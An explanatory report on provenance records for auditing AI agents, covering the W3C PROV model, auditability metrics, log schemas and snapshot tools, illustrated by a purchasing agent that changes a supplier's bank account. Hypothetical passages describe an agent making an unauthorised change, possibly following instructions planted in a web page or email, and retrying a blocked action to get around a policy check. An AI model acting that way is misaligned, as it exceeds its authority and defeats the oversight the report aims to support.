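# Provenance for auditing AI: recording the prior state, the changes made and the authority behind them

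## What is provenance, and why does an audit of an AI system need it?

Provenance is a record of what went into something, what activity produced it, and who was responsible. Archivists and art collectors used the word long before computer scientists did. It has become important for artificial intelligence because some AI systems now edit database records, send emails and run commands, and when one of those actions goes wrong, somebody has to work out what happened. An audit examines the evidence to decide whether the behaviour met a stated rule. An auditor of an AI action needs to know what the system looked like beforehand, what the AI changed, and who had authorised the change.

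### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a database or send an email on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. The terminology is not quite settled. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the part that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and uses "scaffold" as a synonym. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from.

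*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and finally the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use an outside service, for instance to print a file's contents. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user and no further call. By then the agent may have made hundreds of calls.

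Since the calls and their results pass through the harness, the harness usually writes the log.

An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what the agent did. A coding agent might end with "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the machine. Anthropic similarly separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An action's effect is what it changed in the world, and an auditor has to keep that effect separate from what the user requested and what the agent reported.

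### One row in a supplier database

Suppose a company keeps a database row for each supplier and numbers every version of the row. An employee asks the company's AI purchasing agent to update a supplier's address. The agent reads the row at version 17. A clerk then corrects the supplier's phone number, which creates version 18. The agent writes version 19 with the new address and a different bank account number, which the employee never mentioned.

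The log has one line about the write: a time, and the words "row updated".

An auditor cannot tell from that line what the row contained before the change. The agent had read version 17 of the row but overwrote version 18, and the line records neither version. So the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working from stale data, or whether the overwrite erased the clerk's phone number.

The line also doesn't show what the agent changed. "Updated" could mean a new address, a new address and a new account number, or a write that left every value the same. Nor does the line show who authorized the change. It doesn't record that the employee asked for an address change. Someone in the finance department may have approved the new account, or the agent may have taken the number from an email it read during the task. The log would contain the same two words whether the agent made a routine correction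 or diverted the supplier's payments to a fraudster.

### From works of art to databases

In the art world, provenance is the record of who has owned a work. *Metadata and provenance management* (2010) explains that scholars and collectors can use this record to check where the work came from, whether it is authentic, and therefore what it is worth.

Archivists use the word differently. Tognoli and Guimarães, in *Provenance*, trace the archival principle to a French instruction of 1841, which required the departmental archives to keep together all the documents that came from one body, family or individual. Archivists who sorted papers by theme had broken the links between them. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives went further, requiring staff to group records by the administrative unit that created them and to leave them in the order the registry office had given them. A Dutch manual of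 1898 spread these rules to most Western archives. The reasoning is that a letter is good evidence of what an office did only while a reader can see which office produced it, and in the course of what business. InterPARES Trust's *provenance*, an entry that compiles archival definitions, includes the same reasoning, that keeping records of different origins apart preserves their context.

The nineteenth-century rules were based on the assumption that a body of records had one creator. According to Tognoli and Guimarães, the archivist Peter Scott argued in 1966 that archives should describe many-to-many relationships between records and creators, because modern offices create, inherit and reuse each other's records. The supplier row is such a record, since a clerk is responsible for version 18 and an agent wrote version 19.

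Computer scientists took up the idea for data that people copy and recombine. Buneman and Tan, in *Why and Where*, use "data provenance" for where an item in a database came from and how it got there. Several formal models followed, and Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, sets out the main ones. Where-provenance traces a copied value back to its source. For the supplier's new account number, that would be the email, invoice or other row that the agent copied it from, if the agent copied it at all. Why-provenance identifies the rows that justify the result of a query. Cheney also complained of a "confusing variety of models and styles" in software for scientific workflows, where researchers wanted to know how a long chain of computations had produced a result.

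According to *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (2016), researchers began to agree around 2006 that they needed a uniform way to represent provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, created an exploratory group in 2009 and a working group in 2011. The working group released a standard called PROV in 2013.

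W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the data model at the core of the PROV standard, describes provenance using three types: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term covers people, organisations and software of any kind, not just AI agents, so this report uses "PROV agent" for W3C's broader sense. The standard also names the relations between these types, including one for a PROV agent that acts on behalf of another.

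Because an entity has fixed aspects, one thing can be several entities as it changes. W3C gives the example of someone driving a car from Boston to Cambridge. There is one car, but "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be two entities, and the drive is the activity that used one and generated the other. In the same way, the supplier has one row, but versions 17, 18 and 19 are three entities. The clerk's correction and the agent's write are activities. The clerk, the employee, the purchasing agent and the company are all PROV agents. A good provenance record would link version 19 to the write that produced it, the write to the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent to the employee who asked for a new address. An auditor following these links would find a request for the address but none for the account number. That might mean that nobody authorised the account number, or only that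 nobody recorded the authorisation, but the auditor would know to investigate it.

Many people will know the word "provenance" from discussions of deepfakes. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) describes how realistic synthetic media made the origin of images and video a public concern, and how the response concentrated on watermarks and tests of authenticity. This kind of provenance covers where a finished file came from and whether anyone has altered it. For agents, Wee argues, the problem is verifying what a system did and under whose authority, which a test of authenticity cannot settle. For example, version 19 of the supplier row may be authentic, in that it still holds exactly what the purchasing agent wrote, and yet contain a new account number that nobody was entitled to enter.

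### Why a log is not yet provenance

A log lists events in the order they happened, while provenance connects a state to the activity that produced it and to the party responsible. A log with more detail than "row updated" helps an auditor, but it may not show where a new value came from. Suppose the company's log records every new value and shows that the agent read the supplier row, opened an email and then wrote the row. The auditor can see the new account number but can only guess its origin. The order of events suggests that it came from the email, but the agent might have read it earlier in another supplier's row, or the model might have made it up.

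*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, gives a very similar case. An agent retrieves a web page and later calls an email tool. A flat log shows both events, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning. This matters because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page in the hope that an agent will obey them. The survey proposes a model that timestamps each event but deliberately does not treat order in time as a connection. One step depends on another only where the record contains an explicit link between them. W3C makes a related point with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but nobody would normally trace the picture back to it.

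Some of the missing connections can be recovered from an ordinary log. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents software that uses agents' chronological logs to rebuild graphs of what depended on what. In tests on two collections of runs, the graphs revealed dependencies and patterns of work that the raw sequence does not show. The work is preliminary, and there is no benchmark of correct answers for checking the graphs, so an auditor should treat them as well-informed reconstructions.

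A harness can record which inputs a tool call used and what output it generated. Whether an input changed what the model did next is a counterfactual question, and Wang and colleagues argue that more detailed logging can't answer it. Answering it requires an experiment, such as replaying the step without the email to see whether the same account number appears. They advise designers of auditable agents to log at the level of steps and put their remaining resources into the means to replay those steps and a protocol for judging whether the evidence supports what the agent claimed. That seems right for the supplier case, where even a log of every token the model produced would leave the email's influence uncertain.

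### Auditing depends on what the system kept

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for a human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information it should have withheld. The company must find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. To do so, it needs records of the prior state, the changes made and the authority behind them, because a change is the difference between two states, and whether it was allowed usually depends on who had authorised it.

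Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditing and auditability, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from the evidence and checking it against policy. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict. They break auditability down into five conditions, from the recording of actions to the integrity of the evidence.

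The separation is useful because one of the three can be present when another is missing. The supplier's customer may hire an excellent auditor, who compares versions, reads the permission settings and interviews the clerk. But the auditor cannot recover version 18 if the database discarded it when the agent wrote version 19. This is the reason for Nian and colleagues' main claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. It also means that the people who build the system have to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

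Engineers already have observability tools for watching software as it runs, but Nian and colleagues do not think these are enough. A dashboard may show every prompt and the name of every tool, yet omit who approved an action or on whose behalf the agent took it. They describe a log that records a call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. "Row updated" is an entry of this kind. They say most deployed agent systems would leave the company in the email case without confident answers. That may well be true, but they examined only open-source projects, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have audit records that outsiders cannot see.

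Blocking forbidden actions in the harness matters a great deal, as Nian and colleagues accept, but it doesn't remove the need for an audit. The actions that get through still need a trace, and so do the cases in which a person overrides the block. In the supplier example, a rule that lets the purchasing agent edit supplier rows would have let version 19 through.

They also argue that audits will remain important as models become better behaved, because many failures arise outside the model, in tools, outside services and human approvals that change after deployment. A conscientious purchasing agent could have copied the new account number from a genuine supplier notice or from a convincing forgery, and version 19 would look the same in both cases.

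## What must a record contain before an auditor can reach a verdict?

An audit of a single action ends in a verdict, and Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict to the records it needs. They write the verdict as five slots:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

The action under audit is $s$, the context in which the agent took it is $c$, the policy result $\nu$ is either "comply" or "violate", the responsible party or chain of parties is $r$, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record against alteration. A finished verdict on version 19 of the supplier row might be that, according to a log with signed entries, the purchasing agent was acting for the employee and broke the company's rule on bank details by replacing the account number during a task to change the address.

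### Five conditions and how to measure them

For each slot, Nian and colleagues define two metrics and a condition that the record must meet, which they call a dimension. The table gives the main metric for each dimension and the result of applying it to the log line "row updated".

| Dimension | Slot | Main metric | Result for "row updated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | $s$ | Record fidelity: of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, the share that the record preserves | Close to zero, with no row identifier and no values |
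| Lifecycle coverage | $c$ | Phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that appear in the record | The write appears, but the reading of the row and any approval do not |
| Policy checkability | $\nu$ | Decidability rate: the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record | Zero for any rule about contents or approval |
| Responsibility attribution | $r$ | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain from the executor back to the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) | Zero |
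| Evidence integrity | $\sigma$ | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from no protection to signed entries | Depends on how the company stores the log |

A cruder companion metric to record fidelity is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all. A log with one "row updated" line for every write would score 100% on this metric but almost zero on fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious of the five. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final send, an auditor can't distinguish a run with no blocked attempts from a retry that got around the policy. The purchasing agent might likewise have tried to change only the account number, been refused, and then submitted the same number together with the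 address.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in phase coverage. If no approval phase appears in the log, either nobody approved anything or nobody recorded the approval, and an auditor can't tell which from the metric. Markers for the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The responsibility chain for version 19 runs from the database tool to the purchasing agent to the employee. A log that names only the tool and the agent recovers two of the three links, which is a failure under attribution completeness. This seems right, because an auditor who can't trace the chain back to the employee can't find out what the employee asked for.

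An execution counts as auditable when seven of the metrics meet thresholds that the deployer chooses. For now the framework works better as a checklist than as a score, because Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds and haven't yet measured all five dimensions in a complete audit of one deployed system.

### How one missing field blocks a verdict

The framework covers only structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a log against such a rule gives "comply", "violate" or $\bot$, which means the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

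Proposition 1 of the paper says when the third result is unavoidable. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that policy $\pi$ needs, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could help to decide it (there must be at least one). Let $\hat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L})$ be the fields about step $s_i$ that an auditor can recover from the log $\mathcal{L}$. Then

$$\exists f \in F_\pi \ \text{such that}\ f \notin \hat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L})\ \text{for all}\ s_i \in S_\pi \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

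If a policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied.

Suppose the purchasing company requires a second person to approve any change of bank details. To check this rule, an auditor needs four fields: the old account number, the new account number, the person who requested the change, and the person who approved it. Suppose also that the company has replaced "row updated" with a much better log, which has the old and new contents of the row, the employee's name, exact times, and every other call the agent made that day, but no approver field. The auditor cannot tell whether someone in finance approved the new account, perhaps by phone, so the result is $\bot$. Another ten thousand entries in the same format would not change the result, because they would all lack the approver field.

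Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and the proof is short. A policy is decidable only if the recovered fields together include everything in $F_\pi$, so one missing field makes it undecidable. That premise is a definition, and read literally it is slightly too strong. If a write changed only the address, the old and new account numbers match, so the rule on bank details doesn't apply and an auditor can return "comply" without knowing about any approver. The proposition holds if $F_\pi$ means the fields needed for the case in hand. On that reading, version 19 is still undecidable because its account number changed.

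A missing field is also different from an empty one. If the system always fills in the log's approver field when someone approves, a blank beside version 19 is evidence of a violation. *OOM-RL II* (2026), which proposes a manifest of provenance fields for each action, recommends marking unavailable fields explicitly and not inferring them from later data. Filling in the likely approver from an organisation chart would turn $\bot$ into a verdict without adding evidence.

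An auditor needs these fields to reach a verdict, but they are not sufficient. A log can have all of them and still be wrong, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often records its own approvals. A claim that covers many actions, such as "the agent made no unapproved changes this quarter", also needs a record that includes all of those actions.

Some evidence suggests that missing fields are a practical problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed agent logs through a monitor for rules about the history of a run. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for those rules the monitor could only flag risky types of action. Any rule of the form "approval before payment" would have returned $\bot$. However, the logs came from existing collections of agent runs, and companies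 may keep better ones.

Putting a fact in its own field also makes it much easier to find. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared structured queries with plain text search on synthetic incidents. The structured queries for guardrail decisions and delegations returned only relevant results. With text search, about one hit in 77 was relevant for guardrail decisions and one in 13 for delegations.

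### The supplier row as a PROV graph

A list of fields doesn't show how the facts connect. The PROV standard has relations for this, and W3C also defines a notation for writing them down. The agent's edit of the supplier row needs five statements:

```
used(agent_edit, row_v17)
wasGeneratedBy(row_v19, agent_edit)
wasDerivedFrom(row_v19, row_v17)
wasAssociatedWith(agent_edit, purchasing_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing_agent, employee, agent_edit)
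```

The edit used version 17 and generated version 19, and version 19 derives from version 17. The purchasing agent was responsible for the edit and made it on behalf of the employee. An auditor starts from version 19 and follows these statements back to version 17, the agent and the employee.

The clerk's correction adds a second activity, which used version 17 and generated version 18. The graph now forks at version 17, showing that the agent's version 19 was built on version 17 and not on the clerk's version 18. A list numbered 17, 18, 19 would suggest that each version was built on the one before. PROV's wasInvalidatedBy relation, which links an entity to the activity that ended its existence, would link version 18 to the agent's edit.

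Whoever builds the provenance graph has to know how the agent's tool wrote version 19. If the tool replaced the whole row with values based on version 17, the phone number the clerk entered in version 18 is gone. If it wrote only the columns being changed, the phone number survived, and version 19 derives from version 18 as well as version 17.

The last of the five statements records that the employee delegated the work. Under W3C's definition, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In the standard's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV doesn't specify to what degree. The delegation relation also has no built-in place for the limits of the delegation, so the statement would look the same whether the employee had asked for a new address, a new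 account number, or both.

PROV can hold this information in other ways. The relation wasAssociatedWith has an optional field for a plan, the steps a party intended to carry out, which could hold the employee's message. An approval could be an entity that is attributed to someone in finance and used by the edit. W3C works through a similar record for its own documents, in which auditors can check that a publication request came before each working draft.

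PROV leaves most details optional, including an entity's value, so a valid graph might contain the name "row_v17" but not the row's contents. *OOM-RL II* warns that a compatible schema doesn't make an archive complete, and advises that identifiers should point to fixed content, never to the latest version. If "row_v17" were only a link to the live row, an auditor who followed it after two more updates would find version 19.

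### Extending PROV to models and evidence

PROV has no special terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them, drawing on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each tool execution as an activity. A tool execution can be informed by one or more model calls, each of which uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. The model's record includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

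Souza and colleagues designed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model scores the options for the next layers, and an agent uses a language model to choose one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. With the graph, a researcher can start from a strange decision, find the prompt and response behind it, trace bad data to its origin, and follow its effects forward. They demonstrated such queries on an imitation of this workflow, which is still under development, but report no measurements of accuracy or cost.

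For version 19, this would let the auditor open the exact prompt behind the write and search it for the new account number. If the number appears only in an email, that email is the likely source. If it appears nowhere in the prompt, the model probably made it up.

The extension records authority in less detail. It links people and organisations to a whole campaign of work, which is reasonable for a printing experiment but too coarse to show who approved one change to one row. The first implementation also records only the agent's ID and name, although the model can include the versions of the agent's tools and other settings.

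Wang and colleagues went further in their survey of execution provenance and defined nine relations for agents. They took three of these from PROV unchanged: Use, Generate and Derive. Another four are stricter or narrower forms of PROV relations:

- **Update** means that a new version has taken an old version's place. PROV's nearest relation, revision, implies that the new version keeps much of the old content. Version 19 updates version 18 even if nothing that the clerk wrote is left in it.
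- **Invalidate** marks something as no longer usable while keeping it in the record. If the supplier rang to say that it had never changed banks, the call would invalidate the claim that the new account was theirs, and the auditor could still see that claim.
- **Trigger** means that a step would not have happened without some cause, as the write would not have happened without the employee's request.
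- **Depend-on** means that a step would have gone differently, for example with another account number, if the agent had not read the email.

The remaining two, Support and Contradict, have no counterpart in PROV, because PROV records how things came about and doesn't compare their content. One item supports another if, assuming it is true, it gives enough reason to accept the other. The annotator decides in advance how much reason is enough. A third party can judge whether one item supports another from the two texts alone. For example, an email announcing a new account supports the claim that the supplier has changed banks, and a signed letter of the same date with the old account number contradicts that claim.

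Some of these relations are more reliable than others, so Wang and colleagues record the origin of each link. The harness can log Use and Generate directly. Depend-on always has to be inferred, for instance by replaying the run without the email. Support and Contradict are either judged by a person or a model, or asserted by the agent itself, which is the weakest origin. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a logged link between the email and the write than to the agent's statement that the email justified the new number.

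None of the nine relations links an action to the person who permitted it. Wang and colleagues considered "Authorized-by" and "Responsible-for" but left both out because the works they surveyed express delegation and policy indirectly, though they still regard both as candidates. The supplier case is a good argument for including "Authorized-by". Support is the nearest substitute, since an approval supports the proposition that a second person agreed. But Support depends only on content, so a forged email that reads "finance has approved this" would support the proposition just as well as a real approval. Authorisation depends on who issued the approval and what power they had.

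### Is there a slot for the old value?

Nian and colleagues argue that five dimensions are enough because any proposed sixth either reduces to one of the five or is a constraint on the design. Timeliness, for example, falls under policy checkability, where they measure the delay before a violation can be determined. Privacy is a design constraint because it limits what a system may record. They admit they have no formal proof. The argument also depends on the verdict having the right slots, since the dimensions come directly from those slots.

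In the paper's formal model, the verdict doesn't take into account the value that held before a change. The context of a step seems the natural place for that value, but it consists of things like approval state, the chain of callers and the phase of the run. These describe what the agent was doing and don't include the supplier row. The phase coverage metric doesn't require the earlier value either, since a phase counts as observed once the record shows that it occurred and what kind of phase it was. A log could score 100% on this metric and contain neither the old account number nor the clerk's correction.

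The model also gives each step an input and an output, so a record can include version 17 as the output of the agent's read. But the clerk worked outside the agent's run, so even a perfect record of the run might not include version 18, the one the agent overwrote. Version 18 would appear only if the database returned the old row in response to the write, or if something else had saved a copy.

The requirement to record old values fits better under record fidelity, which Nian and colleagues measure against the fields needed to reconstruct an action's "externally meaningful effect". If the effect of a write is a change, those fields include the old values. For a row update, they might be the row's identifier, the old values and the new values, so a log without the old values would score two out of three. Someone who took the effect to be just the new contents would list only the identifier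 and the new values, and would score the same log two out of two.

The paper's example fits the second reading better. It describes Aegis, an agent firewall built by members of the same team, as supporting high record fidelity because it records each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. For version 19, those fields would contain the new address, the new account number and perhaps a message that the write had succeeded, but they would not normally contain the earlier values.

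Policy checkability requires the old value only when a rule depends on it. The company can't apply its rule on bank details without the old account number, because nobody could tell that the number had changed. No rule in the example concerns phone numbers, so the record could omit the clerk's correction and every policy would still be decidable.

So the claim that five dimensions suffice holds up in this test, but only because record fidelity can be read broadly enough to include the old value, which context doesn't cover. An engineer who followed the five dimensions by name could easily build a system that scored well but left an auditor unable to establish what had changed.

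The agent's own state before the write is a similar case. When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. If the employee had written "change the address only", that instruction might have disappeared before the agent made the edit. A log of phases and tool calls could show that the harness summarized the conversation without showing what the summary left out. In Shah and Kathrotia's own tests of 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, records of what passed between the agent's stores of information revealed violations that logs of phases or tool calls did not.

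Other proposed schemas vary in how strictly they require the old value. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field for effects, which can hold the difference between the old and new states, but a return value or an error message would also fill it. Shah and Kathrotia attach identifiers for snapshots of the environment to each action. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires the proof, approval, identity, change and outcome to appear in one record, but makes digests of the state optional. It argues that an auditor needs only enough state to re-check the authorisation and does not have to reconstruct the whole outside world. That limit is sensible, but the auditor would still need the old account number, because the need for a second approver depends on whether the number changed.

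*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, says that without these records an audit can inspect the current value but can't recover the history behind a past action. In the supplier's case, the auditor could read only version 19.

The fields below combine these schemas with the needs of the supplier case. If a value is unavailable, the entry should state that.

| Fact | Field | Entry for version 19 | Question left open without it |
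|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | Version the agent read | 17 | Was the agent working from stale data? |
| Prior state | Version the write replaced, with its contents | 18, with the corrected phone number | Did the write erase the correction? |
| Prior state | Rules and software in force | Version of the bank-details rule; versions of the model, harness and tools | Which rule applied, and which system acted? |
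| Change | Call as executed, with all arguments and the time | New address and new account number | What did the agent tell the database to do, and when? |
| Change | Resulting state, read from the database | Full contents of version 19 | Did the write take effect as sent? |
| Change | Source of each new value | Employee's message for the address; an email, or "unknown", for the account number | Where did the account number come from? |
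| Authority | Agent and principal | Purchasing agent, for the employee | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Authority | Scope of the request | Address only | Did the request cover the account number? |
| Authority | Approver, exact change approved, and time | A named person in finance, or "none" | Did a second person approve this change before the write? |

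## How can the state before the AI acted be established?

The prior state is the condition of the agent, its surroundings and the rules in force just before an action. Any of these can change between actions, and a company has to preserve each differently.

### What the prior state includes

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the state an agent decides from as the system prompt (its standing instructions), the definitions of its tools and the full message history. The harness sends these to the model as its context. An auditor also needs to know which model received it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends recording the model, its version, the prompt template and the sampling settings used on the day of the decision, so that an auditor can explain why a second run came out differently. Many agents also have a stored memory of notes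 from earlier tasks, which the harness loads into the context.

The surroundings include the files and running processes on the agent's machine, and data held elsewhere, such as the supplier row. The company can freeze and copy the machine, but it often can't do that with an outside service, which the agent reaches only through the operations the service offers.

The rules in force are the agent's permissions, the harness's checks and policies such as the one on bank details. If the company introduced its second-approver rule an hour after the agent wrote version 19, the write did not break that rule. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that runs agents and logs rule changes as events alongside the tool calls. An auditor can read such a log up to the time of the write to see which rules applied.

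### Copies, references and records of what the agent read

A full copy of the state can include things that nobody thought to log, such as an installed package or a half-written file, but its size is a drawback. E2B, which provides isolated environments for agents, reports that saving a whole virtual machine takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory.

A reference to an immutable version takes up almost no space. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that writes a short manifest for every run, listing the tool's version, the commit (a saved version of its code), the model, the settings, and a hash of each main input. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so an auditor can detect an unrecorded edit. By default, the tool stores only hashes of its prompts and responses, to limit the data it holds. An auditor can use a hash to confirm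 that a document is the original but can't recreate the document from it, so a reference helps only while somebody keeps the version it points to. A model name isn't an immutable reference if the provider later reassigns it to a newer model.

The harness can also record everything the agent read. This record is the best evidence of what information the agent had when it acted, and it is fairly easy to collect because tool results already pass through the harness. The record omits anything the agent didn't read, such as version 18 of the supplier row.

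The purchasing company would do best to combine these methods. It could store references to the model, tools and rules, record every read to establish the context, and keep a copy of the row the agent overwrote.

How the company organises its saved files also matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of QuantHarness, a system in which agents develop trading strategies. A language model played the auditor and had to return the exact location and matching hash of each piece of evidence, with a fixed budget of lookups. When the files were linked and organised by stage of work, the model found all the evidence, and all 44 runs could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no run could be replayed in either case. An auditor allowed more lookups would probably find more in the unorganised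 files, since they contained all the evidence.

### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

Copy-on-write makes something close to a full copy affordable, because the system stores only what changes after the snapshot. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, used it to build a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. Its file system is a stack of layers:

1. The original files sit in read-only layers, with an empty writable layer on top. When a program opens a file, the system searches from the top down and uses the first copy it finds.
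2. When the agent edits a file, the system puts the changed blocks in the writable layer and leaves the original alone.
3. To take a checkpoint, the system makes the writable layer read-only and adds a new empty layer above it. It doesn't copy any files at this point.
4. Later edits go into the new layer, so the layers below still hold the files as they were at the checkpoint.
5. To roll back, the system returns to the list of layers it recorded at the checkpoint and adds a fresh writable layer.

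This saves a lot of work because agents change little at a time. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues examined, the average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

DeltaBox treats memory in a similar way. It makes a frozen duplicate of the running process, which shares memory with the original. When one of them changes a page of memory, the system copies only that page. To roll back, DeltaBox starts a new process from the frozen duplicate. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the duplicate.

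Some coding agents use the version-control system Git to restore only the files and leave the processes running. Suppose the purchasing agent has started a script that loads a local list of suppliers into memory, edits it and saves it. If an engineer restores only the file, the script still has the edited list in memory and may save it again. Restoring only the script's memory leaves the old list in memory and the edited one on disk. Either way, an auditor examining the machine would see a combination that may never have existed during the run. DeltaBox avoids this by saving files and memory together between actions, while the agent is idle. On a rollback, it switches to the saved files before it lets the process continue.

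Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other methods that restore both files and processes. They replayed recorded searches in which an agent tried to fix real bugs in open-source projects and often went back to an earlier point.

| Method | Mean checkpoint time | Mean rollback time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files, then re-run the earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Incremental snapshots of a Firecracker virtual machine and its disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
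| Process checkpoints with separate file snapshots | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox makes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the 10.83 ms this takes causes no delay. Checkpoints and rollbacks took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox.

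For an audit, the checkpoint time matters much more than the rollback time. An auditor can wait 14 seconds for a state to load, but the company has to make a checkpoint at every action it wants to preserve. The 1.86 ms figure requires the frozen duplicate to still be in memory. Restoring from disk took 9.29 ms, which is still fast.

DeltaBox is designed for search and training, so a company would have to adapt it for audits. It can delete checkpoints that the search no longer needs, including ones an auditor might want, and it doesn't save files outside the task's own folder. It also can't undo changes on remote services, so if the supplier database is on another server, DeltaBox could restore the purchasing agent's machine and still leave version 19 in place.

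### Including a remote database

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, tie the agent's machine and the remote services it uses into one restorable point, which they call a statepoint. To create one, Planarian waits for any running commands and remote calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It saves the process memory and files, records the agent's position in its sequence of remote calls, and then lets the sandbox continue. The statepoint is valid only if every step succeeds.

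Many remote services offer neither snapshots nor an undo operation, so Planarian puts a proxy between the harness and the service. Before a database write, the proxy saves the current values of the rows that the write will affect. After the write, it records the keys that identify those rows. These two steps and the write form a single transaction, so the database carries out all three or none. To roll back, Planarian undoes the agent's remote changes in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. The proxy refuses any request that it can't make reversible. The prototype supports SQL database operations.

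In the supplier case, the proxy would save the old row at the moment of the write. It would therefore save version 18, which contains the clerk's correction. A record of the agent's reads would lack this version, because the agent had read version 17. The transaction would also have to lock the row so that nobody could edit it between the save and the write.

The rollback is less dependable, because Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, and here the clerk did. If Planarian had created a statepoint just after the agent read version 17, rolling back to it would restore the contents of version 18, because the clerk's edit isn't in the proxy's log. If the clerk had made another correction after version 19, the rollback could erase it by restoring the older saved values. An auditor can still rely on those values as evidence of what the agent overwrote.

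Planarian also deliberately leaves the agent's conversation unchanged during a rollback, so that the agent remembers what it has already tried. A statepoint therefore captures the agent's environment but not its context, which the company would have to save separately.

Planarian slows tasks only slightly, adding 3% to the completion time of 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database. On nine system-administration tasks, with a snapshot after every tool call, it added 1%, while full snapshots added 20%.

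### Row versions and commits

A company can answer many questions about prior state without freezing a machine. If its database keeps the contents of every old row, the log entry for the agent's write only has to include the version the agent read, say 17, and the version it replaced, say 18. An auditor can then look up both. An ordinary database can keep old rows by copying each one to a history table when it is overwritten. Guo and colleagues also point to Dolt, a database with Git-like operations, and Neon, which can create copy-on-write branches of a PostgreSQL database.

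An auditor who has only one of the two version numbers could misread the change. Suppose the agent's tool rewrote the whole row, including the old phone number. An auditor who had only version 17 would see the same phone number in version 19 and wouldn't realise that a correction had been lost. With only version 18, the auditor would see the old number replace the corrected one and might think the agent had done this on purpose.

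The company could prevent the mismatch by having the database refuse a write if the row has changed since the agent read it. *Always-On Agents* describes a similar proposal for delayed actions, in which the system rechecks the conditions behind an approval at execution and blocks the action if they no longer hold. With the database check, the purchasing agent would have had to read version 18 before writing version 19, and one version number would have been enough.

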